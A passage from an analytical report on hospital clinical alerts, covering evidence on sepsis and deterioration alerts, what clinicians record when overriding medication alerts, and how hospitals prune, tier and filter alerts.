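Clinicians confirmed 71% of the true alerts they evaluated and about 25% of the false ones. Their review nearly doubled the PPV, from 27% among evaluated alerts to 51% among confirmed ones, but they dismissed almost three in ten patients with sepsis. Some of the confirmations counted as wrong may have been right, because early antibiotics can stop an infection before it damages the organs, and the patient then never meets the criteria for sepsis.

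Several findings fit the explanations of alert fatigue in the previous section. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the past 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss true alerts in the evening and at night. Emergency staff, and clinicians who had recently used the tool, responded more often. The result for recent users does not fit simple desensitization, although it may arise because people who like a tool tend to use it more.

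A later analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval, 1.7 to 5.1) than among the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

All patients in that analysis had an alert, and it compared those whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly with those whose clinicians did not. These groups probably differed from the start. In the earlier TREWS data, clinicians more often dismissed true alerts when key symptoms of sepsis were missing or when the patient was severely ill. Sepsis is easy to recognize in a patient with a fever, a cough and falling blood pressure, and doctors know which antibiotics to give. A patient with heart failure, slowly failing kidneys and no fever is harder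 to diagnose and treat, and might be more likely to die even if the doctor confirmed the alert at once. Clinicians may also confirm an alert promptly because the ward is quiet or because they suspected sepsis before the alert appeared.

The researchers adjusted for recorded severity and symptoms, but a chart does not fully record how obvious a case looked at the bedside. Earlier antibiotics also probably do not explain the whole difference. Confirmed patients received their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner. Dutta and colleagues cite an estimate that each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, which would account for a reduction of about 7%, less than half of the 18.7%. Prompt confirmation could have brought other benefits, such as earlier fluids or closer monitoring. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the company that licenses TREWS.

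### Responses to deterioration alerts

Deterioration alerts cover a wider range of emergencies than sepsis alerts, and clinicians do not respond promptly to many of them. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 35,627 ward admissions, of which 2,906 triggered an alert. Responding was optional, and staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the flagged patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients who received this response and 2.07% of the other flagged patients. After adjustment, in-hospital deaths were also about a third less common among those who received it.

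The trial compared two groups defined by how clinicians responded, so it has the same weakness as the TREWS comparison. Timing is another weakness, because a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert may have had no time to be reassessed, and would then be counted as an arrest in the group without a response. The percentages correspond to only about 46 arrests in total, so moving a few such patients between the groups would noticeably change the result.

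A more convincing design compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. If the threshold is 60, someone who scores 61 is nearly as ill as someone who scores 59, but only the first triggers an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this regression discontinuity design to study 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The alerts came from the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100, and prompted nurses and doctors on four general medicine units to review the patient together. The intervention reduced a combined outcome (calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points.

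A rapid response team is a small group of critical care staff who come to the ward when a patient is getting worse. Counting its visits as a bad outcome is debatable. If the joint review makes a nurse and a doctor confident enough to manage without the team, the combined outcome improves even if the patient does not. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* instead reports more escalation as a success. When care teams there received deterioration alerts, patients were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, and fewer died. Escalation is a step in treatment and can be right or wrong, so deaths are a safer measure for comparing these programs. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* is also most informative about patients near the threshold, who are less ill than those with the highest scores.

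### Notifying the rapid response team automatically

Normally a nurse or doctor on the ward has to decide whether to call the rapid response team, and some hesitate, in part because they fear raising a false alarm. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of nurses' experiences with these calls, cites evidence that late calls are associated with longer stays and more deaths. A deterioration alert sent to the nurse gives her another reason to call, but she still has to decide.

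RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, sends alerts directly to the rapid response team's phones when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index passes 60. Leaders chose the team over the bedside nurse or attending physician to save paperwork and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The message gives the main reason for the alert. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

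Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician, and colleagues published an evaluation of the program in NEJM AI in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarizes the results for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

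The notification is automatic, but the team still decides how to respond. Even after the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no recorded activation. The exceptions explain some of these, and in others a team member may have resolved the concern by phoning the ward. In effect, RWJBarnabas moved the power to override from a ward nurse with several other patients to a specialist whose job is to respond to emergencies. That specialist now receives alerts from the whole hospital and could also develop alert fatigue.

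The program probably did not cause the whole fall in deaths. The odds of death fell by 24% in the crude figures and by 18% after adjustment for differences in risk, a drop of roughly 3.3 percentage points in the death rate. There were 12.2 extra activations per 100 stays, so more than one in four would have had to save a life for them alone to explain the fall, which is hard to believe. Rutgers Health reports that Nahass and colleagues credit the whole package, including staff training, greater awareness and alerts in the record.

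A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of other changes made around the same time. RWJBarnabas was finishing a move to Epic's record system around the time it introduced the alerts. The score depends on vital signs and nursing assessments, so if training led nurses to check patients more often, more patients with mild illness may have scored above 60. That would have lowered mortality in the high-risk group even if the alerts saved no one. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study of version 1 of the sepsis model that raises a similar doubt. The odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began, but they warn that staff may have started to diagnose milder cases.

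Before-and-after studies without a separate comparison group are common in this field. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) found 36 of them when it reviewed sepsis prediction and recognition programs, and only eight primary studies that qualified for full review.

### Randomized trials

A randomized trial assigns alerts to patients or wards by chance, so prompt doctors and easy cases should be spread evenly between the groups. In 2014 Kollef and colleagues reported a randomized trial in St. Louis of an approach much like the one RWJBarnabas later used. Software sent deterioration alerts directly to the rapid response team for a randomly chosen group of the 571 high-risk patients. Mortality was 7.3% with the alerts and 7.7% without, and transfers to intensive care were also nearly equal, though stays were about a day shorter with alerts. The trial had only about 43 deaths,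 too few to detect an 18% reduction in mortality, so it does not refute the New Jersey result.

A sepsis alert at Stanford also made no detectable difference in a randomized trial of 1,123 patients, which Downing and colleagues reported in 2019. Doctors ordered new antibiotics within three hours about as often whether or not the alert was displayed. The alert was interruptive, but doctors could close it and carry on.

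MetroHealth had more success with the first Epic model, despite its poor accuracy elsewhere. Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022 that, among 598 emergency patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. The pharmacist's follow-up may have mattered more than the model, because a second person had a reason to act if the doctor did nothing.

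The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives comes from a stepped-wedge trial in Saudi Arabia (Arabi and colleagues, 2024), in which 45 wards in five hospitals switched on electronic sepsis screening in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening (95% confidence interval, 7% to 23%). The alert used a simple bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Because more wards had the alert in the later months, the result depends on how well the analysis separated the alert's effect from other improvements over time.

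No comparable result exists yet for the cardiac arrest alerts, but a planned trial should provide one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, set out the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial in several South Korean hospitals. The hospitals will start using the alerts in random order, and the results will include patients whose alerts go unanswered as well as those whose doctors respond.

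## What clinicians record when they override

Clinicians who evaluated a TREWS alert recorded whether they thought the patient had sepsis, and researchers could compare those answers with what happened later. Many order-entry systems similarly prompt clinicians for a reason when they override a medication alert. The clinician picks a reason from a menu or types one, and the software stores it with the alert. Most of these entries are vague and take no thought to produce, so they may not show whether clinicians considered the alert or just closed it.

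### How systems collect reasons

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a year of interaction alerts from ten US health care organizations. Two of the ten required a reason for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave a reason for 37% of overrides overall, with rates at individual organizations ranging from 8% to 82%. The menus had between 3 and 100 options. Seven of the ten organizations included options that make no sense for a drug interaction, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used the same list for every type of alert. Clinicians chose irrelevant options almost 85,000 times.

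No standard list of override reasons exists. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) combined 150 reasons from six health systems and software developers with reasons from published studies, then sorted them into six groups, such as doubts about the evidence or conflict with the patient's wishes. The researchers intend these categories for people who analyze overrides and consider the wording unsuitable for a clinician's screen.

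Hospitals collect override reasons for three main purposes. Having to answer may make the clinician pause, an explanation may save the pharmacist a phone call, and repeated complaints may lead designers to a faulty alert. These purposes call for different questions, because a pharmacist needs to know what the doctor will do about the danger, while a designer needs to know whether the alert should have appeared. "Will monitor" answers the pharmacist's question, but a designer can't tell from it whether the alert prompted the monitoring or the doctor had already planned it.

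Override reasons also can't help colleagues who never see them. Wright and colleagues report that reasons rarely reach outpatient pharmacies. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* cites software that showed prescribers' reasons to no one, and recommends showing them to nurses and pharmacists. Not sharing reasons is most dangerous with options such as "Defer to pharmacist", because the software may not notify the pharmacist and the doctor may believe that someone else has taken over the problem when nobody has.

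There is little sign that requiring a reason for an override changes prescribers' decisions. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies and found that prescribers did not seem to accept more alerts when they had to justify an override. The comparison is weak because the hospitals and alerts differed, and because a prescriber may reconsider and still rightly override. Requiring a justification may have more effect if prescribers know colleagues will read it in the chart.

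### What clinicians enter

The most common entry varies with the menu. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a system that accepted only free text. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied one with a menu much like Boston's. The table compares these two studies with three others. The Riyadh figures cover all medication alerts, while the others cover interaction alerts.

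| Setting | How clinicians answered | Most common entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US Veterans Affairs centers, 2003–04 | Required free text | Blank, 53% | Grizzle and colleagues |
| Boston primary care, 2009–11 | Required menu | "Will monitor as recommended", 44% | Slight and colleagues |
| Two hospitals in Riyadh, 2015–17 | Required menu | "Physician Approved Override", 43% | Alsaidan and colleagues |
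| Ten US organizations, 2016 | Menus, mostly optional | "Will monitor" and similar, 40% of reasons given | Wright and colleagues |
| One hospital in Medina, 2020 | Menu | "Will monitor as recommended", 33% | Alanazi and colleagues |

Clinicians often choose "will monitor" where the menu offers it, but the 40% figure for the ten US organizations largely reflects one organization's menu. That organization required a reason for every override and supplied two thirds of all the reasons in the data. Only five of the ten organizations offered such an option.

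At the Veterans Affairs centers, prescribers had to explain every override of a "critical" interaction, yet more than half of the explanations were blank, probably because the software accepted a space as an answer. Two pharmacists rated a reason useful if the prescriber had noted the danger and described a way to reduce it. Only 20% of critical-alert overrides met that standard. "Patient has been taking combination" did not count unless the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated it, because the pharmacist would otherwise have to call and ask.

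Menus prevent blank entries, but clinicians can still choose answers that explain nothing. In Riyadh, "Physician Approved Override" merely restates that the physician overrode the alert, and another 38% of entries were "No Overridden Reason Selected", which was also a menu option. Physicians typed a reason for 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Some menu choices were also careless. Physicians chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so at least 19,500 of those answers were for other kinds of alerts.

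Pharmacists' entries can be just as uninformative. At nine outpatient pharmacies in one US health system, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024. They chose the first of the software's four buttons, "Clinician Reviewed", for 89.4% of the alerts. They could also add a comment, but did so for only 78 (about 1%) of the 6,923 interaction alerts, all of which warned of severe or contraindicated combinations. They chose "Benefit Outweighs Risk" for two of the 452 contraindicated combinations. Some pharmacists may have read the chart or called the prescriber before clicking, but a colleague could not tell from the record whether they had.

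A better menu of reasons can make override entries more informative. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 20 prescribers work through simulated orders with both a free-text box and a redesigned alert that offered a set of reasons. The redesign increased the number of clinically appropriate reasons by a median of three per prescriber. However, prescribers can pick a sensible reason from a list without having thought of it, so the redesign may have improved the wording of their reasons more than their judgment.

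### Whether doctors do the monitoring they promise

In the Boston chart review by Slight and colleagues, some reasons held up much better than others.

| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | Confirmed in the chart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

Prescribers' statements about future care seem much weaker evidence than their statements about the patient's history, since the least reliable reason required the doctor to remember a separate task later, while the most reliable described the past. Hussain and colleagues cite the 36% figure as grounds for not counting "will monitor" as acceptance of an alert, although some earlier studies had counted it.

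Forgetting may not explain all the missing tests. A fifth of the sampled alerts involved simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle, and the criteria for monitoring muscle damage required a creatine kinase blood test within 12 weeks. Many doctors order that test only if the patient reports muscle pain. They could reasonably say they were monitoring the patient, though a missing INR test for a patient on warfarin would be harder to defend.

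The published percentages imply that staff physicians, the more experienced group, carried out about 47% of their stated intentions, compared with 75% for the other prescribers. The researchers did not adjust for the drugs or reasons involved, so something other than experience may explain the gap.

### Using reasons to find faulty alerts

Designers would learn most from clinicians who say that an alert is wrong. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018) studied overrides given that reason in six intensive care units. Giving a reason was optional, and clinicians chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. The researchers reviewed the 93 that involved dose, allergy or interaction alerts and judged 61 of those overrides (66%) appropriate.

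The allergy overrides were the most useful, with 40 of 48 judged appropriate. In most of these the patient had since tolerated the drug, but some exposed errors in the record. For example, someone had recorded a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Clinicians corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries, so the others could keep triggering the same alerts. The hospital's previous software had offered to delete a wrong allergy during the override.

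Reviewers judged none of the 15 interaction overrides appropriate. That result depends heavily on their criteria, because they rejected an override if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely. Most of the 15 alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QTc. A doctor whose patient is on a heart monitor may click "Inaccurate warning" to mean that the danger is real but already under control. The menu did not let doctors explain this by adding a comment to a coded reason. With only 15 cases, the true share of appropriate overrides could be as high as about 20%.

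Free text can be more revealing, especially when the clinician is annoyed. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, followed up a chance discovery by a student reading override comments at Partners HealthCare in Boston. The alerts were reminders and warnings based on local rules, and 120 of the 282 active rules had at least ten comments. The researchers compared samples of these comments with patients' records and found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken, meaning they had fired at least once against their own logic. Another 13 did not use relevant information in the chart.

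One rule was supposed to warn about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. Fixing the rule cut its alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, an immune suppressant, even if they used it only as eye drops.

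To find such rules faster, the team ranked them by the share of comments containing words and punctuation that suggested irritation. Of the top 20 rules, 16 were broken or needed improvement, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from a random 20. A trained text classifier found 17, too small a gain to justify the extra work. Ranking rules by how often clinicians commented on them found only 8, so the wording of comments was a better guide than their frequency. The hospital now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the rules and highlights those that suggest irritation.

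*Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes how Vanderbilt researchers later used a large language model to summarize 3,919 comments on eight alerts, after removing entries such as "ok" and what looked like passwords. Both methods miss rules that fail to fire when they should, because clinicians comment only on alerts they see.

### Whether a reason is evidence of judgment

A recorded reason is evidence of judgment only if clinicians who have weighed the alert choose it more often than those who have not. Suppose the pharmacists properly weighed half of their alerts, and clicked "Clinician Reviewed" for 84% of those and 95% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they fit the observed total of about 89%. The pharmacists would have weighed 47% of the alerts marked "Clinician Reviewed" (84 / (84 + 95)), compared with 50% of all alerts, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from the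 label about whether they had weighed an alert.

The button's position may explain much of its popularity. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one so they can continue with the order, particularly when the list is long. A hospital could test this by rearranging the options for some users. If the most popular option changed with the arrangement, the recorded reasons would reflect the layout more than the patients.

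Legal worries can also distort the reasons clinicians record. Wright and colleagues note that a reason recorded at the time may be useful if a patient later alleges malpractice. "Will monitor" sounds more careful than "not clinically significant", so a doctor worried about being sued may choose it even if she doesn't plan to monitor the patient. The entry is a poor defense if the chart shows that she never ordered the monitoring test.

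Rarely used options are better evidence, because clinicians are less likely to choose them by habit. In the intensive care study, even the doctor who used "Inaccurate warning" most often chose it for only 39% of their overrides, which suggests the choice was deliberate. Even so, reviewers thought it was the wrong choice for all 15 interaction alerts.

A clinician who gives no reason for an override may still have thought about the alert. In Boston, prescribers chose "Other" without an explanation for 80 overrides, and Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. Often the patient had received both drugs before. A doctor who knows that may see no point in typing it, but reviewers can't be sure that the reason they found was the one the doctor had in mind.

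### Linking reasons to actions

Wright and colleagues recommend short menus of override reasons written for the particular drug pair, and alerts that let clinicians immediately take the precautions they promise. A doctor who chose "will monitor" for warfarin and an antibiotic could order the INR test in the same window. The window would also let her stop the older drug. Some systems let doctors cancel only the new order, so a doctor who agreed with the alert but wanted to stop the older drug had to override the alert and remember to stop that drug later. Under the recommendations, a doctor who deferred to a colleague would have to name the colleague, who would have to review and approve the order. Only one of the ten organizations had linked precautions to orders, and only for a few interactions.

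The Boston software let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert, but they completed only 36% of the monitoring they promised. Offering the order is probably not enough. The software could instead open the order automatically when the doctor chooses "will monitor", with the test and date filled in.

The kidney disease alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* shows how prefilled orders can go wrong. It appeared when the doctor opened the chart, with a blood pressure drug and a blood test already selected. To close it, the doctor had to accept the orders, postpone the alert or choose a reason for overriding it. In 661 of 742 overrides (89%), the reason was something the doctor said they would do, such as repeat the blood pressure measurement or talk to the patient. Accepted orders still needed a signature, and doctors signed only about a third of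 those for blood tests. In four cases a doctor apparently prescribed a drug by mistake. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it.

But doctors also acted on the advice outside the alert window. Patients whose doctors saw the alert received a recommended action in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% under usual care. Counting only the orders signed from the alert would therefore understate its effect.

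To reduce the risk of mistaken orders, the software could fill in an order only after the doctor has chosen the matching reason, and only for tests, not drugs, since an unnecessary INR test does less harm than an unintended prescription. It could also check a few days later whether the test had been ordered, and remind only the doctors who had not ordered it. At the rate found in Boston, about two in three promises would lead to a reminder, which would add to the alert burden, but the hospital could measure from its own log how often doctors keep their promises. Reviewers would still have to read the chart to judge "benefit outweighs risk", because that reason has no matching order.

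## Removing, tiering and filtering alerts

A hospital that finds a useless or faulty alert can retire it, downgrade it so that it no longer interrupts, limit it to fewer patients or staff, or fix its logic. A large hospital has too many alerts to review them all closely, but a few usually cause most of the burden. Mayo Clinic had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, excluding drug-interaction and allergy alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides.

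Hospitals most need to review their alerts after changing record systems. When Brigham and Women's Hospital moved to commercial software in 2015, it lost much of its local tailoring, which explains the fivefold rise in alerts. It also lost its hard stops for the most severe interactions. Ng Teng Fong General Hospital in Singapore also moved to a commercial system in 2015. It had no resources to prune its alerts until early 2019, according to *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023).

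### How Vanderbilt reviewed its alerts

In 2020 Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) recruited clinicians to review its alerts in two rounds of about three months each, under the name Clickbusters. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe the process. The organizers first made an inventory of the hospital's 419 alerts, which covered guideline reminders as well as warnings, and sorted them into 141 groups by topic. They then ranked the groups by a burden score:

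burden = all alerts shown + 10 × interruptive alerts overridden

The flu vaccine group, for example, had 39,740 alerts and 6,681 interruptive overrides, so its score was 39,740 + (10 × 6,681) = 106,550, the 11th highest. The factor of 10 reflects a judgment that an overridden pop-up is much more of a nuisance than a passive display. Because the score doesn't account for danger, reviewers can use it to choose which alerts to examine, but not to decide which to remove.

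Each volunteer took charge of one or more alerts, with help from a clinical expert and the person who had built the alert. The volunteer read the alert's logic, checked which departments received it and how often they accepted it, and looked up why the hospital had introduced it. The volunteer then reviewed a random sample of cases, especially overrides, along with the comments clinicians had typed. McCoy and colleagues also recommend writing individually to the people who receive the alert most often. Experts on the topic should not decide alone, because a breast surgeon, for example, may favor a cancer screening reminder that only primary care doctors will see.

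The volunteer then asked whether the alert should exist and, if so, how to improve it. VUMC (2022) reports that the program's sponsors decided on the recommended changes or passed them to clinical committees. Builders made the changes in a test version of the software, preferably one or a few at a time, and kept the old version in case they needed to restore it. After release, the team was supposed to monitor the number of alerts, the comments and any related measure of care. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital management research, likewise advises managers to track safety after a change instead of relying on the override rate.

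The 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 alone, changed 42 and turned off 10. Weekly alerts fell by about 71,000 from 488,425, or roughly 15%, after adjusting for changes in the number of unmodified alerts. But a single alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of that reduction. The volunteer who found it was a primary care physician with no certificate in building alerts. The other 51 changes together removed about 6% of the hospital's alerts.

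McCoy and colleagues call the reduction "clicks busted", which overstates the relief. Only 42,982 of the weekly alerts were interruptive at the start, so at least 28,000 of the 71,000 that disappeared must have been passive displays that nobody had to click away. Still, the program took little time. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and volunteers spent from two hours to more than twenty. Prizes included a "golden mouse" trophy and a gift card for the most clicks removed, which could have encouraged reckless deletion, but 32 alerts were left unchanged, which suggests that it didn't.

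### Seven alerts in Singapore

The Singapore team concentrated on seven interruptive alerts that made up about 81% of the monthly total in 2018. One reminded doctors to record that a newly admitted patient should receive full resuscitation. The hospital already assumed this for everyone unless the record showed otherwise, so the team turned the alert off after consulting ethics leads. Another prompted doctors for a reason whenever a urinary catheter had been in place for more than three days. Infection specialists thought training would work better, and the team removed that alert too.

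Four of the seven alerts were reminders to review the patient's allergies. They appeared whenever anyone opened the ordering screen, even just to look. They went to nurses, who had no permission to verify allergies in the system, while an error kept them from dentists, who needed them. The team made the reminders appear only when someone entered a medication order, stopped sending them to nurses and started sending them to dentists. Nurses had been receiving about 69,000 alerts a month from the seven and had acted on about six of them. By 2021 they received 183 a month.

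Across the hospital and its partner sites, interruptive alerts fell by 59.6% between 2018 and 2021, from a median of 297,178 a month to 120,093, even though the number of different alerts rose from 54 to 360. At about six seconds per alert, the reduction saved staff about 300 hours a month.

It is less clear whether clinicians became more responsive. Ng and colleagues report that the share of alerts clinicians acted on rose from 8.0% to 54.7% overall, and from 32.6% to 72.6% for the seven revised alerts. The two starting figures can't both be right. If clinicians acted on 32.6% of the seven alerts, which made up 81% of the total, they acted on at least 26% of all alerts. The number of alerts acted on each month rose from about 24,000 to 66,000 if the 8.0% figure is correct, but fell from at least 79,000 to 66,000 if the 32.6% figure is correct.

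### Finding alerts that malfunction

An alert malfunctions when it does something its designers did not want, because of faulty logic, outdated medical content, a confusing screen or a clash with another alert. Clinicians' irritated comments at Partners HealthCare exposed many broken rules, but that method depends on clinicians choosing to write comments. Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for malfunctions at Mayo Clinic by plotting how often each alert was overridden over six months. They marked any point where the frequency began a change that at least doubled or halved it. The frequency was stable for eight of the 11 most overridden alerts and climbing sharply for the other three.

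The team showed the charts to a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and analysts. The panel could usually explain the overrides of the stable alerts. The most frequent alert was an instruction to physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines, and clinicians overrode it 99% of the time. It fired if a physician opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. An alert about suicide risk relied on old entries, such as depression in the problem list, instead of the reason for admission. But the panel attributed four of the eight to regulatory or documentation requirements. A hospital may have to keep such alerts however often nurses dismiss them, though it can change when they appear.

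Nobody on the panel recognized one of the alerts that were firing more often, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. The alert had surged in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19, and interviews with clinicians and managers indicated that the likely cause was a mismatch between the old rule and the new policy. An alert can therefore become faulty without any change to its code, and a review of the code alone would have missed this problem.

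Plots of overrides are much better at finding alerts that fire too often than alerts that have stopped firing. A plot would show a sudden drop in a common alert, but if a warning should appear only twice a year, months without one look normal. Hospitals therefore also need to enter simulated dangerous orders and check that the alerts still appear.

### Tiering and expert lists

Tiering sorts alerts by severity so that only the most serious interrupt clinicians or block orders. It should help doctors tell a dangerous interaction from a trivial one without stopping to read. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction checker in 2004 and 2005. Only one displayed alerts differently by severity. Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians complied with 29% at the tiered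 hospital and 10% at the other.

The tiered hospital blocked orders that triggered the most severe alerts, so compliance with those alerts was 100%, compared with 34% at the untiered hospital. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test because clinicians could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% with tiering and 10% without, though differences in staff, patients or habits between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. Clinicians at the untiered hospital also accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they recognized some of the dangerous combinations without help from the display.

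Someone still has to decide which interactions belong in which tier. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014) summarizes a 2012 study by Shobha Phansalkar and colleagues that sought to identify the interactions that should always trigger a warning. Disagreement between clinicians and system designers and fear of liability had stalled earlier attempts. Phansalkar's group then convened another panel, which included software vendors and a representative of the US Food and Drug Administration, to find interactions whose alerts could safely stop interrupting clinicians. The panel agreed on 33, each covering whole classes of drugs.

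Experts have trouble ranking interactions because severity depends on more than the two drugs. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts wanted to weigh a combination's danger against its benefit, but the benefit varies with the patient and the disease, and database vendors can't see either. One panelist said an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. The field also hasn't agreed on how many severity levels to use. The Veterans Affairs system used two, while First DataBank, a major US supplier, used four.

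A hospital can also start with a short list and add to it. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a 2,600-bed general hospital whose pharmacists wrote rules for 150 widely used and error-prone drugs. In about 18 months the rules produced 18,666 alerts, or about 34 a day across the hospital, and doctors overrode 15% of them, far below the rates for commercial databases. A fair comparison would also have to count the dangerous orders that a longer list would have caught.

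The American Medical Informatics Association also favors short lists. Its *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends showing interaction alerts only for severe risks, and none for drugs from the same order set, a prepared group of orders for one condition. It also recommends dropping duplicate-therapy alerts for drugs taken "as needed". This could remove many alerts at a hospital like the ones in Riyadh, where duplicates made up four in five alerts. But two as-needed orders for acetaminophen can add up to an overdose, so the hospital should first make sure its dose check counts both.

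### Filtering by patient data

A tier applies to every patient who takes the same two drugs, whereas a filter shows or hides the alert based on the patient's own record. The review *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* cites a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut interruptive interaction alerts by 40% by suppressing some interaction alerts and filtering others by patient data. Filters are slow to build because each interaction needs its own logic. Malone (2023) describes a federally funded project's decision trees and software for just eight interactions in which patient details matter most.

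Allergy alerts are easier to filter because many can be judged by whether the patient has taken the drug without harm since the allergy was recorded. If so, the alert is probably false. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) tested how often this applies at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Prescribers there received 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any, and overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the drug named in the allergy entry. The rest were for a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

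In 70% of the alerts, the hospital had already given the patient the drug that triggered the warning. Masud and colleagues suggest that a filter might safely suppress between 52% and 70% of all alerts. The lower figure is much easier to defend because it covers only patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. In the other 18% of alerts, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and in some of those cases that earlier dose may have caused the reaction.

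A patient may have received a later dose and then been treated for a rash, so the dose alone does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug. A careful filter would remove the alert only if the patient had received the same drug after the allergy entry, with no new reaction, antidote or allergy treatment recorded in the following days. It could also keep the alert for anyone whose recorded reaction was life-threatening. Masud and colleagues have not tried any filter in practice.

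Prescribers accepted only 1,074 of the year's allergy alerts, and 718 of those were for a drug the patient had received before. Suppressing all alerts for previously received drugs would have removed two thirds of the warnings that changed an order. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, such as replacing a drug the patient tolerated well, but chart reviewers should check them before a hospital turns on the filter.

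Prescribers overrode alerts at almost the same rate whether the patient had received the drug before (98.9%) or not (98.8%). The gap would probably be wider if they had weighed each alert. Masud and colleagues consider it possible that prescribers were overriding automatically. If so, the override rate can't show which alerts are safe to remove, and filters that use machine learning to predict overrides may learn from automatic overrides as well as considered ones.

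### Replacing a pop-up

Some alerts have a worthwhile purpose but are a poor way to achieve it. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes one at the University of Rochester Medical Center. Early in the pandemic, the hospital introduced a red pop-up that appeared as soon as staff opened the chart of any patient with a possible symptom of COVID-19, telling them to order infection precautions. By 2022 it was the most frequent interruptive alert in the health system, at about 8,200 a week, yet only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions ordered.

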